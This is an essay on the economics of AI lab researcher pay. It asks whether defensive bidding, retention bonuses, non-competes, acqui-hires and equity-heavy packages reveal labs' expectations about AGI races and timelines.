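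The Tullock model shows why labs might favor a joint slowdown. Suppose five labs competing for $1 trillion all cut their spending from $160 billion to $80 billion. Each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, but its expected gain rises from $40 billion to $120 billion. If only one lab cuts its spending, its chance falls to 11 percent and its expected gain to about $31 billion. Every lab therefore wants the others to slow down too. But if one lab keeps spending $160 billion while the other four cut to $80 billion, its expected gain is about $173 billion, so an agreement would need some way to detect cheating.

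A lab's call for joint pacing tells us little about whether it believes the race is winner-take-all. Rivals for any large prize, including companies competing for ordinary chatbot customers, could save money by agreeing to compete less, which is why competition law usually forbids such agreements. A lab might also want a slowdown because it fears the technology it is building, regardless of who wins.

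Slowing down alone would be more revealing, and Anthropic has declined to do it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing the company to let outside evaluators work inside it but leaving any slowdown to the industry as a whole. A company that believed the contest was winner-take-all would refuse to slow down alone, but so would one with purely commercial worries if, like Anthropic, it earned most of its money from recent models. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic seems to play down how much it would sacrifice for safety, perhaps because investors are reading. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* observed that the labs kept releasing models while their chief executives called for restraint.

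OpenAI's decision is better evidence, because OpenAI acted alone and gave up sales. But holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow a lab's research. If OpenAI believed that whoever automated research first would win the race, it could keep using the new model internally and lose only some income. A company that expected an endless series of short races would expect to lose more from the delay, since its customers could switch to a rival that month.

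Halting the training of new models sets a lab back further in a race to AGI, because it delays the research itself. The size of the setback depends on how long the halt lasts and what rivals do meanwhile. A lab that stopped for two weeks would lose less than a third of the time a typical leader has stayed in front, and might expect to recover it. If a lab stopped for a year while its rivals carried on, it would be hard to believe that its managers expected the first lab to reach AGI to take everything, unless they feared winning more than losing.

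## How much of an offer is paid to keep a researcher from a rival?

A lab can lose sales when a rival's models improve, so it may rationally pay a researcher more than their work there is worth to keep them from helping a rival. This holds even if the lab doesn't expect a winner-take-all race.

### Pre-emption

Economists first studied this motive in patents. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery compared what a monopolist and a newcomer would pay for the same invention. Suppose the monopolist earns $100 million. If the newcomer gets the invention and enters the market, the two compete on price, so the newcomer earns $30 million and the monopolist's profit falls to $50 million. The newcomer will pay up to $30 million for the patent. The monopolist will pay up to $50 million, the profit it would otherwise lose, even if it never uses the invention. Norbäck et al. (2020) credit Gilbert and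 Newbery with showing why a company might hold a patent it doesn't use, known as a "sleeping" patent.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument fails if companies can trade patents. That objection matters less here because labs can't sell researchers to each other. But a researcher who signs with one lab may join another the following year, while a patent can keep rivals out for up to twenty years, so a lab should pay less for the shorter protection.

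### An auction between two labs

Suppose labs A and B want the same researcher and raise their bids until one gives up. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars.

- Lab A gains 40 from the researcher's work and loses 35 if B gets them, so it bids up to 75.
- Lab B gains 50 from the work and loses 10 if A gets them, so it bids up to 60.

A wins at just over 60. It pays 20 more than the researcher produces for it, but it would have lost 35 by dropping out. If neither lab cared what the other gained, A would stop bidding at 40 and B would win at just over that. The defensive motive therefore raises the price by half, and the researcher goes to the lab where they produce less.

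In this example a third of A's payment is defensive, but an outsider couldn't tell this from the price. If the researcher's work were worth 65 to A instead of 40, A would still pay just over 60, and the work alone would justify that payment.

A's limit also depends on where the researcher would otherwise go. If A is deciding whether to make an offer and sees only an even chance that B will hire them, its expected loss is 17.5 and its limit falls to 57.5. In practice the chance is often high. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), 25 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

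Keeping a researcher from a rival is less attractive when a lab has more rivals. If A keeps the researcher from B, a third lab benefits without paying anything. B can also hire someone else, so A deprives B only of the difference between this researcher and the next best one B can get. That difference may be large when few people can do the job. A headhunter told the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in the report republished by Wallstreetcn, that only about 200 people in China could lead the large-scale training of a new model.

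### Making rivals pay more

High offers can also hurt a rival that keeps all its staff, because it has to pay them more to stay. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a company can profit from raising costs across its industry without driving anyone out of business. It gains if the price it can charge for its current output rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose higher wages add $10 a unit to small companies' costs and $2 to a large company's. If the small companies cut production and the market price rises by $5, the large company earns $3 more per unit.

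Salop and Scheffman list labour among the inputs that a company could use in this way. One of their examples is the Pennington case, in which an industry-wide wage agreement was a heavier burden on small firms, which relied on labour, than on large firms, which relied on machinery. The economist Oliver Williamson analysed the case in a 1968 paper, which Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* describes as one of the earliest accounts of the strategy. Salop and Scheffman's *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987) added "overbuying", where a company buys extra inputs to raise their price for its rivals.

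AI labs differ in a similar way. Suppose a large lab spends $70 billion on equipment and $5 billion on researchers, while a startup spends $1 billion and $500 million. If researchers' pay doubles, the large lab's costs rise by about 7 percent and the startup's by 33 percent. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that even well-funded young labs couldn't offer many employees the cash packages available at Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

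However, Google can easily afford higher pay, and it was one of the companies Meta most needed to catch. The strategy also pays off through higher prices, but the price of using AI has fallen steeply. Meta's offers probably raised startups' costs, but that looks more like a side effect than the aim.

### What a rival gains

Knowledge of its experiments is much of what a lab wants to keep from rivals. Chinese researchers call this knowledge a "recipe", according to Wallstreetcn, and it includes the model's size, the mix of training data, the order of the training steps and the tricks that make them work. One full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million ($14.7 million), so someone who remembers that an approach failed can save a new employer a lot of money. Wallstreetcn credits Zhou Chang, who left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024, with quickly improving ByteDance's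 work on models that handle images and video.

When a researcher leaves for a rival, the old employer still has its records and remaining staff, so it mainly loses exclusive knowledge of its methods. If ten people know those methods, paying one of them to stay protects little unless the other nine stay too. Some candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews, before accepting an offer. Protecting knowledge is therefore a better reason to raise pay across a team than to give one person $100 million.

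A departure can also break up a team. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. Nolan reported that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind. If a lab expects colleagues to follow a researcher who leaves, it has reason to consider their work too when it decides what to offer that researcher. One ByteDance employee told 36Kr that the company keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a rival hires the other.

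The lost time may be worth more than either. On the rough figures used earlier for Anthropic, seven weeks in the lead are worth about $110 million. If a researcher's departure gives those weeks to a rival, the old employer loses about that much and also has to replace the researcher. But a lab would struggle to predict whose departure would make it lose the lead.

### Counter-offers and retention bonuses

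OpenAI's response to Meta is the best-documented case of a lab paying people to stay. On June 28, 2025, the day after Meta signed the four researchers in Gurman and Wagner's report, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something." The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*, which draws on Wired's copy of the memo, reports that Chen and Altman were talking "around the clock" to people with offers. Chen said that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp", but that he wouldn't keep anyone "at the price of fairness to others".

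A counter-offer can cost much more than the same offer from outside, because fairness may require raises for colleagues too. In the auction, suppose the researcher already works at A, and paying them 60 would force A to give 20 colleagues an extra 1 each. Keeping the researcher would then cost 80, above A's limit of 75, so A should let them leave. Apple may have made a similar calculation about Ruoming Pang. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta offered him more than Apple paid any of its leaders except the chief executive, and that Apple declined to counter.

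In August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman announced a "special one-time award" for technical staff. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*, reported that about a third of the workforce would receive it, with key researchers getting millions of dollars and engineers less. The award covered about 1,000 people. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI To Award Million Dollar Bonuses To 1,000+ Staff* (2025) described quarterly payments over two years, so someone who left after six months would presumably miss most of the money.

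Altman attributed the higher pay to "movement in the market". He didn't cite a sudden rise in staff productivity or a greater chance of AGI, so the simplest reading is that OpenAI paid more because other companies were offering more.

These payments show that OpenAI wanted to keep its researchers, but not whether it feared losing their work or feared what Meta would do with it. In the auction, that's the difference between the 40 and the 35. It would help to know whether OpenAI would have paid as much to stop the same people from leaving for a university, where they would have been less of a threat.

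### Paying people not to work

Google DeepMind pays some researchers to stay away from rivals while they do no work for the company, so this pay can be distinguished from pay for research. Its non-compete agreements bar employees who leave from joining a competitor for a set period. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported waits of several months for some staff and a year of paid leave for some senior researchers. One former employee said a year was "forever in AI". Google replied that it used the agreements selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

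DeepMind pays for this leave solely to delay a researcher's move to a rival. If a researcher earned $1 million a year, Epoch AI's ballpark figure for a frontier lab, a year's leave would cost about $1 million, and Google presumably thinks the delay is worth at least that much. This is good evidence that keeping researchers from rivals has some value, but $1 million is only 1 percent of a $100 million offer. Because the researcher agreed to the terms in advance, Google doesn't have to outbid anyone when they leave, so the delay could be worth far more to it than it costs.

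DeepMind also began to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months, to stop competitors from benefiting from them. A lab that delays both its papers and its researchers' moves to rivals probably thinks its knowledge stays valuable for at least several months.

The agreements also have drawbacks. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who now works at Microsoft, called them an "abuse of power" and said that employees wrote to him every week asking how to escape them. He was recruiting for a competitor, so he had a reason to publicise the complaints. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, according to Zeki's data. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring only about two. Zeki's founder linked the decline partly to the stricter rules on publishing.

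British courts will enforce a non-compete if it's reasonable, but California courts won't enforce even a reasonable one. Labs in California can't use a non-compete to delay a researcher's move to a rival, so they have to rely more on pay to prevent it. This could make pay higher in California than in London even if labs in both places had the same expectations of AGI.

### Hiring a team without buying its company

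In an essay, 宁明亮Seerning counts at least six such deals in a little over two years, including Meta's with Scale AI, and puts their disclosed total above $40 billion. The table gives the essay's figures for four of them in which the buyer paid the startup for a licence to its technology.

| Buyer | Startup | Reported payment | People hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Inflection | $620 million for a licence, plus $30 million for a promise not to sue | almost the whole team |
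| Amazon | Adept | about $330 million for a licence | founders and key staff |
| Google | Character.AI | $2.7 billion for a licence | two founders |
| Google | Windsurf | about $2.4 billion, including a licence | core team |

These sums also cover the technology, and much of the licence money can go to the startup's investors, so the totals don't measure researcher pay. By one account of the Inflection deal, early investors got back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they put in, while ordinary employees' options were worth almost nothing.

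A deal like this lets the buyer hire a team's important people together and takes them away from a possible competitor. Google hired people from Character.AI but took only a non-exclusive licence to its technology, so the startup could sell the same rights to others. This suggests that Google mainly wanted the people's future work. The deal would also have stopped them from doing that work for someone else, and the price doesn't show how much Google valued each benefit.

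Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A buyer that wanted to weaken a competitor might have welcomed this, but a buyer that only wanted good researchers could have caused the same damage. The Federal Trade Commission announced a review of such deals in January 2026 but had reached no conclusion by early November.

Noam Shazeer, one of the two founders, became a co-leader of Google's Gemini models after the deal, then left for OpenAI in June 2026. If part of the $2.7 billion was meant to keep him from competitors, it did so for less than two years.

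### Has any lab hired someone only to deny them to a rival?

Labs' efforts to retain their own researchers are well documented, but there is no direct public evidence that an American lab hired a star researcher purely to keep them from a competitor. Alfaro, in *Google DeepMind Has Made the Dream of Some Employees a Reality*, recalls Meta employees who had no tasks during the pandemic and suspected that Meta had hired them to keep them from competitors, though Meta could also have had idle staff because it hired too many people by mistake. That motive is a poor explanation for Meta's star hires of 2025, because the company gave them important jobs and promised them scarce computing power.

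The departures from Thinking Machines Lab are the most suggestive American case. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded the startup in 2025, and investors soon valued it at $12 billion. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from the startup's founding team. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's product business, wrote that the move had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026).

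A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo had seen a chance to hobble Thinking Machines' fundraising. The startup was reportedly trying to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, and investors dislike seeing founders leave. The researcher was in contact with employees there but was guessing about Simo's motives, and also said the departures had more to do with money, as OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Kahn and Goldman also noted that Thinking Machines had released only one product and may have had trouble getting enough chips.

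Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* relayed a rumour that Meta recruited Andrew Tulloch after Thinking Machines rejected its takeover bid, and reported that Daniel Gross joined Meta after it failed to buy Safe Superintelligence. Tech Times' *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) reported that Meta had hired at least seven members of the Thinking Machines founding team by April 2026. A company that tries to buy a startup and then hires its staff probably wants those people for itself, whatever else it hopes to achieve.

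Some moves have little to do with bidding. Ramesh (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*, described a researcher who chose a more structured workplace after months of illness. Fried reported that Metz had moved to Meta by August, about seven months after OpenAI rehired him. A lab that paid mainly to keep people like him from competitors would get very little for its money.

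The closest thing to an admission that a company recruits partly to weaken a rival comes from China. An employee of a large technology company told 36Kr that the company had identified a competitor's ten most important people and was trying to get all of them to leave. It would hire those who were willing to come, and encourage the others to start their own companies and help them find investors. An employer that only wanted their work would have no reason to help them start companies, unless it hoped to profit from the startups. The employee was not named and may have been boasting, and even by this account the company would rather hire these people than merely remove them from the competitor.

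宁明亮Seerning goes further and argues that employers generally set pay by asking what they would lose if a competitor got the person. That's plausible, but the essay includes no employer's own account of how it chose an offer. Its main example is a researcher who saves an employer from a costly failed training run, which would be worth paying for even if no competitor existed.

### How one lab's optimism reaches everyone's pay

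Defensive bidding requires only that the labs are competing for something valuable. Lab A would bid the same whether its loss of 35 came from less advertising revenue, fewer office customers or a smaller chance of reaching AGI first.

A lab's offer can also rise because a rival's beliefs have changed. Suppose B becomes convinced that AGI is near, and the researcher's work becomes worth 64 to it instead of 50. B's limit rises from 60 to 74. A still wins, because its limit is 75, but it now pays just over 74. A's expectations haven't changed, yet an observer who saw its offer rise by 14 might conclude that A had become more optimistic about AGI. If the work became worth 100 to B, B would win at just over 75, a price set by the limit of the more sceptical lab.

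Competition for one researcher also raises pay for colleagues, who can ask for more once they know what a rival would offer. Meta's largest offers went to a handful of people, but within weeks OpenAI was promising bonuses to about 1,000. ByteDance raised its bonus budget by 35 percent at the end of 2025, after a year in which its main AI team lost nearly 70 key technical staff. If Zuckerberg's offers did reflect a belief that superintelligence was close, OpenAI could have raised pay in response without sharing that belief, so its raises are not reliable evidence of its own forecast.

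## What does an equity-heavy offer really cost the lab?

A lab that matches a rival's offer often pays mostly in shares, whose cost is much harder to determine than a salary's. In June 2025 Anthropic gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, 1,717,000 restricted stock units. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they counted as $9.26 million of his 2025 pay and were worth $30.3 million by the end of the year. The same units come to about $143 million at $83 a share, the price investors paid when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

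### Four values for one package

Someone who puts a value on a package may mean any of four things:

- *Headline value*, the newspapers' total, depends on how many years of pay a reporter adds up and which share price they use.
- *Grant value* is what the shares are worth on the day the lab awards them.
- *Accounting expense* is the cost the lab records. It spreads the grant value over the years in which the employee earns the shares, and the total stays the same if the share price later triples.
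- *Realised value* is what the employee finally receives, which depends on how long they stay, when they sell and how much tax they pay.

Suppose Anthropic promised a researcher $5 million of restricted stock in April 2026, vesting evenly over four years. That month some shareholders, including current and former staff, sold shares in a tender offer at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At that price, the grant would be about 193,000 shares. By November, those shares would have been worth about $16 million at the IPO price. Anthropic would still have promised only 193,000 shares, and the extra $11 million would have come from investors willing to pay more for each one.

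| Measure | Amount for the same package |
|---|---|
| Headline value | $5 million in April, $16 million in November |
| Grant value | $5 million |
| Accounting expense | $1.25 million a year for four years |
| Realised value if the researcher leaves after one year and sells at $83 | $4 million before tax |
| Realised value if the researcher stays four years and sells at $10 | $1.9 million before tax |

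The table assumes that Anthropic's accountants would use the tender price, but before a company lists, even the grant value is an estimate. Amodei also received options in June 2025 to buy shares at $2.38, and each option counted as about $4.06 of pay. An option can't be worth more than the share it buys, so the accountants must have valued the shares at no less than about $4.06, well above the exercise price.

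These measures differ widely for Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer. When Anthropic hired him in 2024, it gave him options on 14 million shares at $1.30 each. The shares were worth $18.2 million at that price. His reported pay for 2025 was only $720,250 because he received no new equity that year, but by December his options were worth about $228 million. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* put them at roughly $1 billion in the IPO price range. That last figure could be mistaken for the value of Anthropic's original offer.

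### Who pays for the shares

When a company creates new shares for an employee, it spends no cash. The existing owners pay through dilution, because each of their shares becomes a smaller part of the company. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has 100 million shares, each worth $10. If it gives a researcher one million new shares and the researcher's work adds nothing to the company's value, each share is then worth about $9.90. The researcher has $9.9 million, and the other owners together have lost the same amount.

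Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) reports, from an amended filing, that Anthropic expected to have 13.09 billion shares after the offering and that options and stock units could add about 2.85 billion more. If all of those become shares, they will make up about 18 percent of the company, and an investor who owned 1 percent will own 0.82 percent. At $78 a share, including them raises Anthropic's valuation from $1.02 trillion to $1.24 trillion.

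The founders bear only a small part of this cost. They own about 10 percent of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so a $5 million grant costs them roughly $500,000 together. The grant doesn't weaken their control either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, however many shares the company issues to staff.

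A company can reverse the dilution by buying shares back, but it has to pay the current price. Buying 193,000 shares at the IPO price would have cost Anthropic $16 million, to offset a grant with an accounting expense of $5 million. The accounting expense therefore understates the cost of stock pay when the share price has risen and overstates it when the price has fallen.

Tender offers can give staff cash without costing the lab any. Outside investors were to buy the shares in the sale Anthropic planned in early 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. In the sale that closed in April, 180 million shares sold for about $4.66 billion. They would have been worth $14.9 billion at the IPO price. OpenAI has held similar sales, including one of $6.6 billion in 2025 that valued the company at $500 billion. *AI liquidity* (Wilson,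 2026) reports that staff at the two companies had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026.

An offer of stock in a listed company such as Meta is much closer to an offer of cash, because both sides know the market price when they sign. Meta can also use its advertising profits to buy shares back. Its share price could still double, but it can hardly repeat Anthropic's rise from an exercise price of $2.38 to $83 in 17 months. The same rise would take Meta's value from $1.8 trillion to about $63 trillion. A $100 million offer from Meta is therefore better evidence of willingness to pay than a $100 million offer of shares in a young private lab.

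### Who is counted in Anthropic's $232 billion

Anthropic (2026) announced that its offering closed on November 20, 2026, after the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that staff held an estimated $232 billion in combined wealth, or about $44 million each.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reaches its total by adding 1.774 billion shares under option to 1.027 billion restricted stock units and valuing them all at $83 each. The average is that total divided by Anthropic's 5,300 current employees, although former employees can also hold options and Anthropic grants stock units to other people who provide services to it.

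The $232 billion also overstates what staff had earned. None of the stock units in the calculation had met their service condition by November 19, so $85 billion of the total is for people who still had to stay to receive it. Staff would also have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise their options, which leaves a gain of about $142 billion on them. At the end of September about 61 percent of the option gains had vested, so at the IPO price the vested part was roughly $87 billion.

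However, the total leaves out shares that staff already owned and the founders' main stakes, which Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* puts at $19 billion to $20 billion each. The total presumably does include the founders' more recent options and stock units.

| Anthropic figure | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on all options | $98.2 billion, of which $50.1 billion vested | June 30, 2026 |
| Gain on all options | $119 billion, of which $73 billion vested | September 30, 2026 |
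| Options and unvested stock units, before costs | $232.5 billion | at the IPO price |
| The same awards at the first day's closing price | over $270 billion | November 19, 2026 |
| Stock-unit expense not yet recorded | $23.7 billion | June 30, 2026 |

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*), so the value of the awards rose by about $40 billion in a day without any new promise from Anthropic.

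The accounting figures are much lower. Anthropic recorded stock-based compensation of $1.2 billion in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Neither figure includes the stock units, which would vest only if Anthropic went public. Accounting rules let the company wait until an offering was probable before recording their cost. If the offering had closed on June 30, Anthropic would have had to record $2.9 billion at once.

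Because of this delay, the accounts do not show that Anthropic paid less than OpenAI. Anthropic's workforce grew by about 170 percent in the year to September 2026, so it had about 2,000 employees a year earlier. Divided among them, $1.2 billion is roughly $600,000 each. That is less than OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million, but it leaves out one of Anthropic's main forms of pay.

Nobody outside the company knows how the equity is distributed. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders hold at least $100 million each, while investors who spoke to CNBC put the number at 400 or more. Hill also estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates about 2,800 current and former employees, but it counts only vested equity and assumes a slightly lower valuation.

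Staff who joined early have gained the most, whatever their job. Anthropic's options outstanding at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents. In May 2024 it advertised for an assistant to manage leaders' calendars and expenses, with equity as "a major component" of the pay. The average exercise price that year was $1.30, so someone who received a hypothetical 10,000 options at that price would have gained $817,000 by the IPO. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that "being early is more important, in terms of a financial outcome, than being senior," as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. These fortunes are therefore very weak evidence of how much Anthropic valued any particular researcher.

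### OpenAI's stock pay

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 people in 2025, or about $6 billion in total. In *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor*, Wilkins cites a Wall Street Journal comparison of OpenAI with 18 other technology companies in the year before they went public. Adjusted for inflation, OpenAI's average was 34 times theirs and seven times that of the runner-up, Google in 2003.

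OpenAI was also worth far more than most companies are before they go public. At its $500 billion valuation, $6 billion is 1.2 percent of the company, and that percentage is a better measure of what the owners gave up than the dollar amount. A grant of 0.001 percent of OpenAI would have been worth $5 million at that valuation, but only $500,000 if the company had been worth a tenth as much. A tenfold rise in stock pay therefore doesn't show that a lab has become more generous if its valuation has also risen tenfold.

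OpenAI's British subsidiary recorded £168 million of share-based pay in its 2025 accounts for an average of 110 staff, or about £1.5 million each (roughly $2 million), according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Wages and salaries came to another £87.3 million. Total staff costs were £258 million, up from £60.7 million in 2024.

The subsidiary does commercial work as well as research, so these are not averages for researchers. Growth in the business probably explains some of the increase. A higher share price may explain some too, because it makes a new grant of the same number of shares cost more. None of these figures separates how much equity OpenAI chose to promise from how much investors thought its shares were worth.

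### Why a lab that expects AGI might avoid paying in stock

Suppose a share in a lab sells for $50, and a researcher wants $10 million. The lab can pay cash or give the researcher 200,000 shares. If its managers think each share is worth $25, then in their view paying in stock costs the owners only $5 million. If they think each share is worth $200, it costs $40 million, and they should pay cash if they can.

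Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf worked out the general version of this argument in 1984. In their model, managers who know more than investors and act for existing shareholders may turn down a good investment if they can fund it only by selling shares for less than they are worth. Investors understand this, so they take a new share issue as a sign that managers think the price is high. Myers and Majluf concluded that companies should use their own cash first, then borrow, and issue shares only as a last resort.

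Their paper is about selling shares to investors, but giving shares to staff dilutes the owners in the same way. This is a problem for the claim that high pay reveals a belief in AGI. If a lab is confident that it will reach AGI and profit from it, and thinks investors haven't realised this, it should be reluctant to pay in stock. Large stock offers are easier to explain if managers think investors are too optimistic.

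But managers can expect AGI and still think their shares are fairly priced, because investors may expect it too. The argument applies only when managers are more optimistic than the market. Managers may also expect customers or governments to get most of the gain, in which case AGI wouldn't make the shares worth much more.

The cost also depends on what the researcher believes. If staff are more optimistic than investors, a company might be able to pay them with fewer shares. In a 2007 paper on options for ordinary employees, Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter pointed out that optimism isn't enough at a listed company, because staff can take their salary in cash and buy the shares themselves. The company gains only if its shares are overvalued or if staff prefer the options it offers to the shares they could buy. Bergman and Jenter found that companies used these options more when employees were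 likely to be too optimistic about the stock.

Staff at a private lab usually can't buy its shares on the open market. Suppose the share price is $50, the managers think a share is worth $100 and a researcher thinks it is worth $200. The researcher should be willing to accept 50,000 shares instead of $10 million in cash. The managers value those shares at $5 million, so paying in stock is cheaper for the lab even though they think the shares are undervalued. Meta's shares are publicly traded, so the same researcher could take $10 million in cash there and buy 200,000 shares at $50.

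Anthropic's staff may well have been this optimistic. The company had arranged $5 billion to $6 billion for its tender offer, but holders sold only $4.66 billion of shares. Some may have wanted to keep their stock, but limits on who could sell may also have reduced the total. The terms also weren't final when the larger figures were reported.

The founders' sales are another clue to what managers thought of the price. The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the IPO, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), or about 1.4 percent of what they owned. Managers who thought $83 was far too high would have wanted to sell more, but they might have held back because a large sale by the founders would have alarmed investors, for the reason Myers and Majluf gave.

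### Are private labs simply short of cash?

An obvious reply to Myers and Majluf is that young labs pay in stock because they have nothing else to pay with, and this explains Anthropic's early options well. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026, but $95 billion of that came from two funding rounds earlier that year. In the five years before, it had raised at most $46 billion, which had to cover computing power as well as people.

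Saving cash is a weaker explanation for the stock units Anthropic granted in 2026. The company had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It expected to record its $23.7 billion of stock-unit expense over an average of about two years, or roughly $11 billion a year, and it could have paid that much in cash for some time. But it had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, so managers who cared most about having enough chips might still have wanted to save cash.

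Borrowing may not have been a good option for Anthropic, though Myers and Majluf would recommend it before issuing shares. Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic would like to use debt "at some point in the future" and hoped to become "investment grade", meaning credit-rating agencies would consider its debt relatively safe. A lab that can't yet borrow cheaply has to fund itself mainly with equity.

Undervalued shares cost a lab just as much to give away when it is short of cash. A lab that sells shares to investors to pay a researcher dilutes its owners just as much as one that gives the researcher the shares. If managers think a $50 share is worth $200, they should issue it only if they can turn the $50 into more than $200 of value for the company. Managers who think that chips and researchers will decide who reaches AGI might believe they can. So paying in stock is some evidence, but not proof,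 that a lab isn't much more optimistic than its investors.

Another reply is that labs want to tie staff to the company's results. Stock is a weak incentive to work harder at a company with 5,300 employees, since most of them have almost no effect on the share price, but it is much better at keeping people. The researcher with $5 million of stock from April 2026 would have had $12 million still to vest after a year if the price had stayed at $83. A rival would have to replace that $12 million to hire the researcher, even though the same stock was worth only $3.75 million when Anthropic promised it.

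Benson told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic, because staff understood what they could lose. This incentive to stay may weaken now that the company has listed. Staff could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its results for 2026. People who can sell their vested shares have less reason to stay for them, but they still lose their unvested shares if they leave.

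A lab that pays in stock to keep its staff only needs to expect the shares to stay valuable. It doesn't need a view on when AGI will arrive, and the same method works for any company whose share price is rising.

### Start-ups as an alternative to a job offer

A star researcher can also turn down every lab and start a company. Suppose investors would value that company at $12 billion, as they did Thinking Machines Lab, and the researcher would keep 5 percent, worth $600 million on paper. If the stake has a one-in-five chance of keeping that value and is otherwise worthless, its expected value is $120 million. A researcher who doesn't mind risk would then refuse a lab's offer of $100 million.

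Most people dislike risk, and might prefer a certain $50 million to a small chance of $600 million. A founder's shares can also be worth less than their portion of the headline valuation, because investors often have the right to be repaid first. Still, when investors will fund new labs at valuations in the billions of dollars, a researcher has a much better alternative than an ordinary salary, and an established lab has to beat it.

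This could explain why the largest reported offer went to a start-up founder. If Andrew Tulloch had owned a tenth of Thinking Machines (a hypothetical share), his stake would have been worth $1.2 billion on paper. Meta reportedly offered him $1.5 billion, a figure it disputed, which would have been only 25% more than that stake.

When a new lab backed by venture capital competes for a researcher, investors' expectations help set the researcher's pay. A venture capital fund can lose only what it invests in a company, and one great success can make up for the losses on many failures, so the fund may back a new lab at a high valuation even if it thinks the lab will probably fail. An established lab that wants the same person then has to offer pay based partly on the fund's hopes, even if the established lab's own managers think AGI is decades away.

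Pay could fall for the same reason. Investors had become more nervous by the time Anthropic listed, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq had fallen more than 11 percent since early October. If investors stopped funding new labs, researchers would lose their best alternative, and labs could offer less without changing their minds about when AGI will arrive.

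## Do contract terms, hiring plans and refusals point to short timelines?

Offers can rise or fall with investors' mood, so their total size is a poor guide to a lab's timeline. How a lab spreads the money over the years could be a better guide, because a lab that expects AI to take over research within two or three years has little reason to pay a researcher for the years after that.

### What a short timeline would do to a contract

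Suppose a researcher's work is worth $25 million a year to a lab, and the two sides are negotiating a four-year package. The table shows the most the lab should pay under different expectations.

| What the lab expects | Years 1 and 2, each | Years 3 and 4, each | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still do the research throughout | $25 million | $25 million | $100 million |
| AI takes over after two years | $25 million | nothing | $50 million |
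| AI takes over after two years, and work before then is worth twice as much | $50 million | nothing | $100 million |
| AI takes over after two years, and work before then is worth three times as much | $75 million | nothing | $150 million |

Work done just before automation could be worth more because it affects when automation arrives and which lab achieves it first. A short timeline can therefore raise the total, lower it or leave it at $100 million, but in all three cases the money is paid in the first two years.

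A lab that expects AGI in about two years should avoid long commitments and time retention bonuses to its most important projects. It should also hire few junior researchers, because someone who needs a year of training would have only one useful year left.

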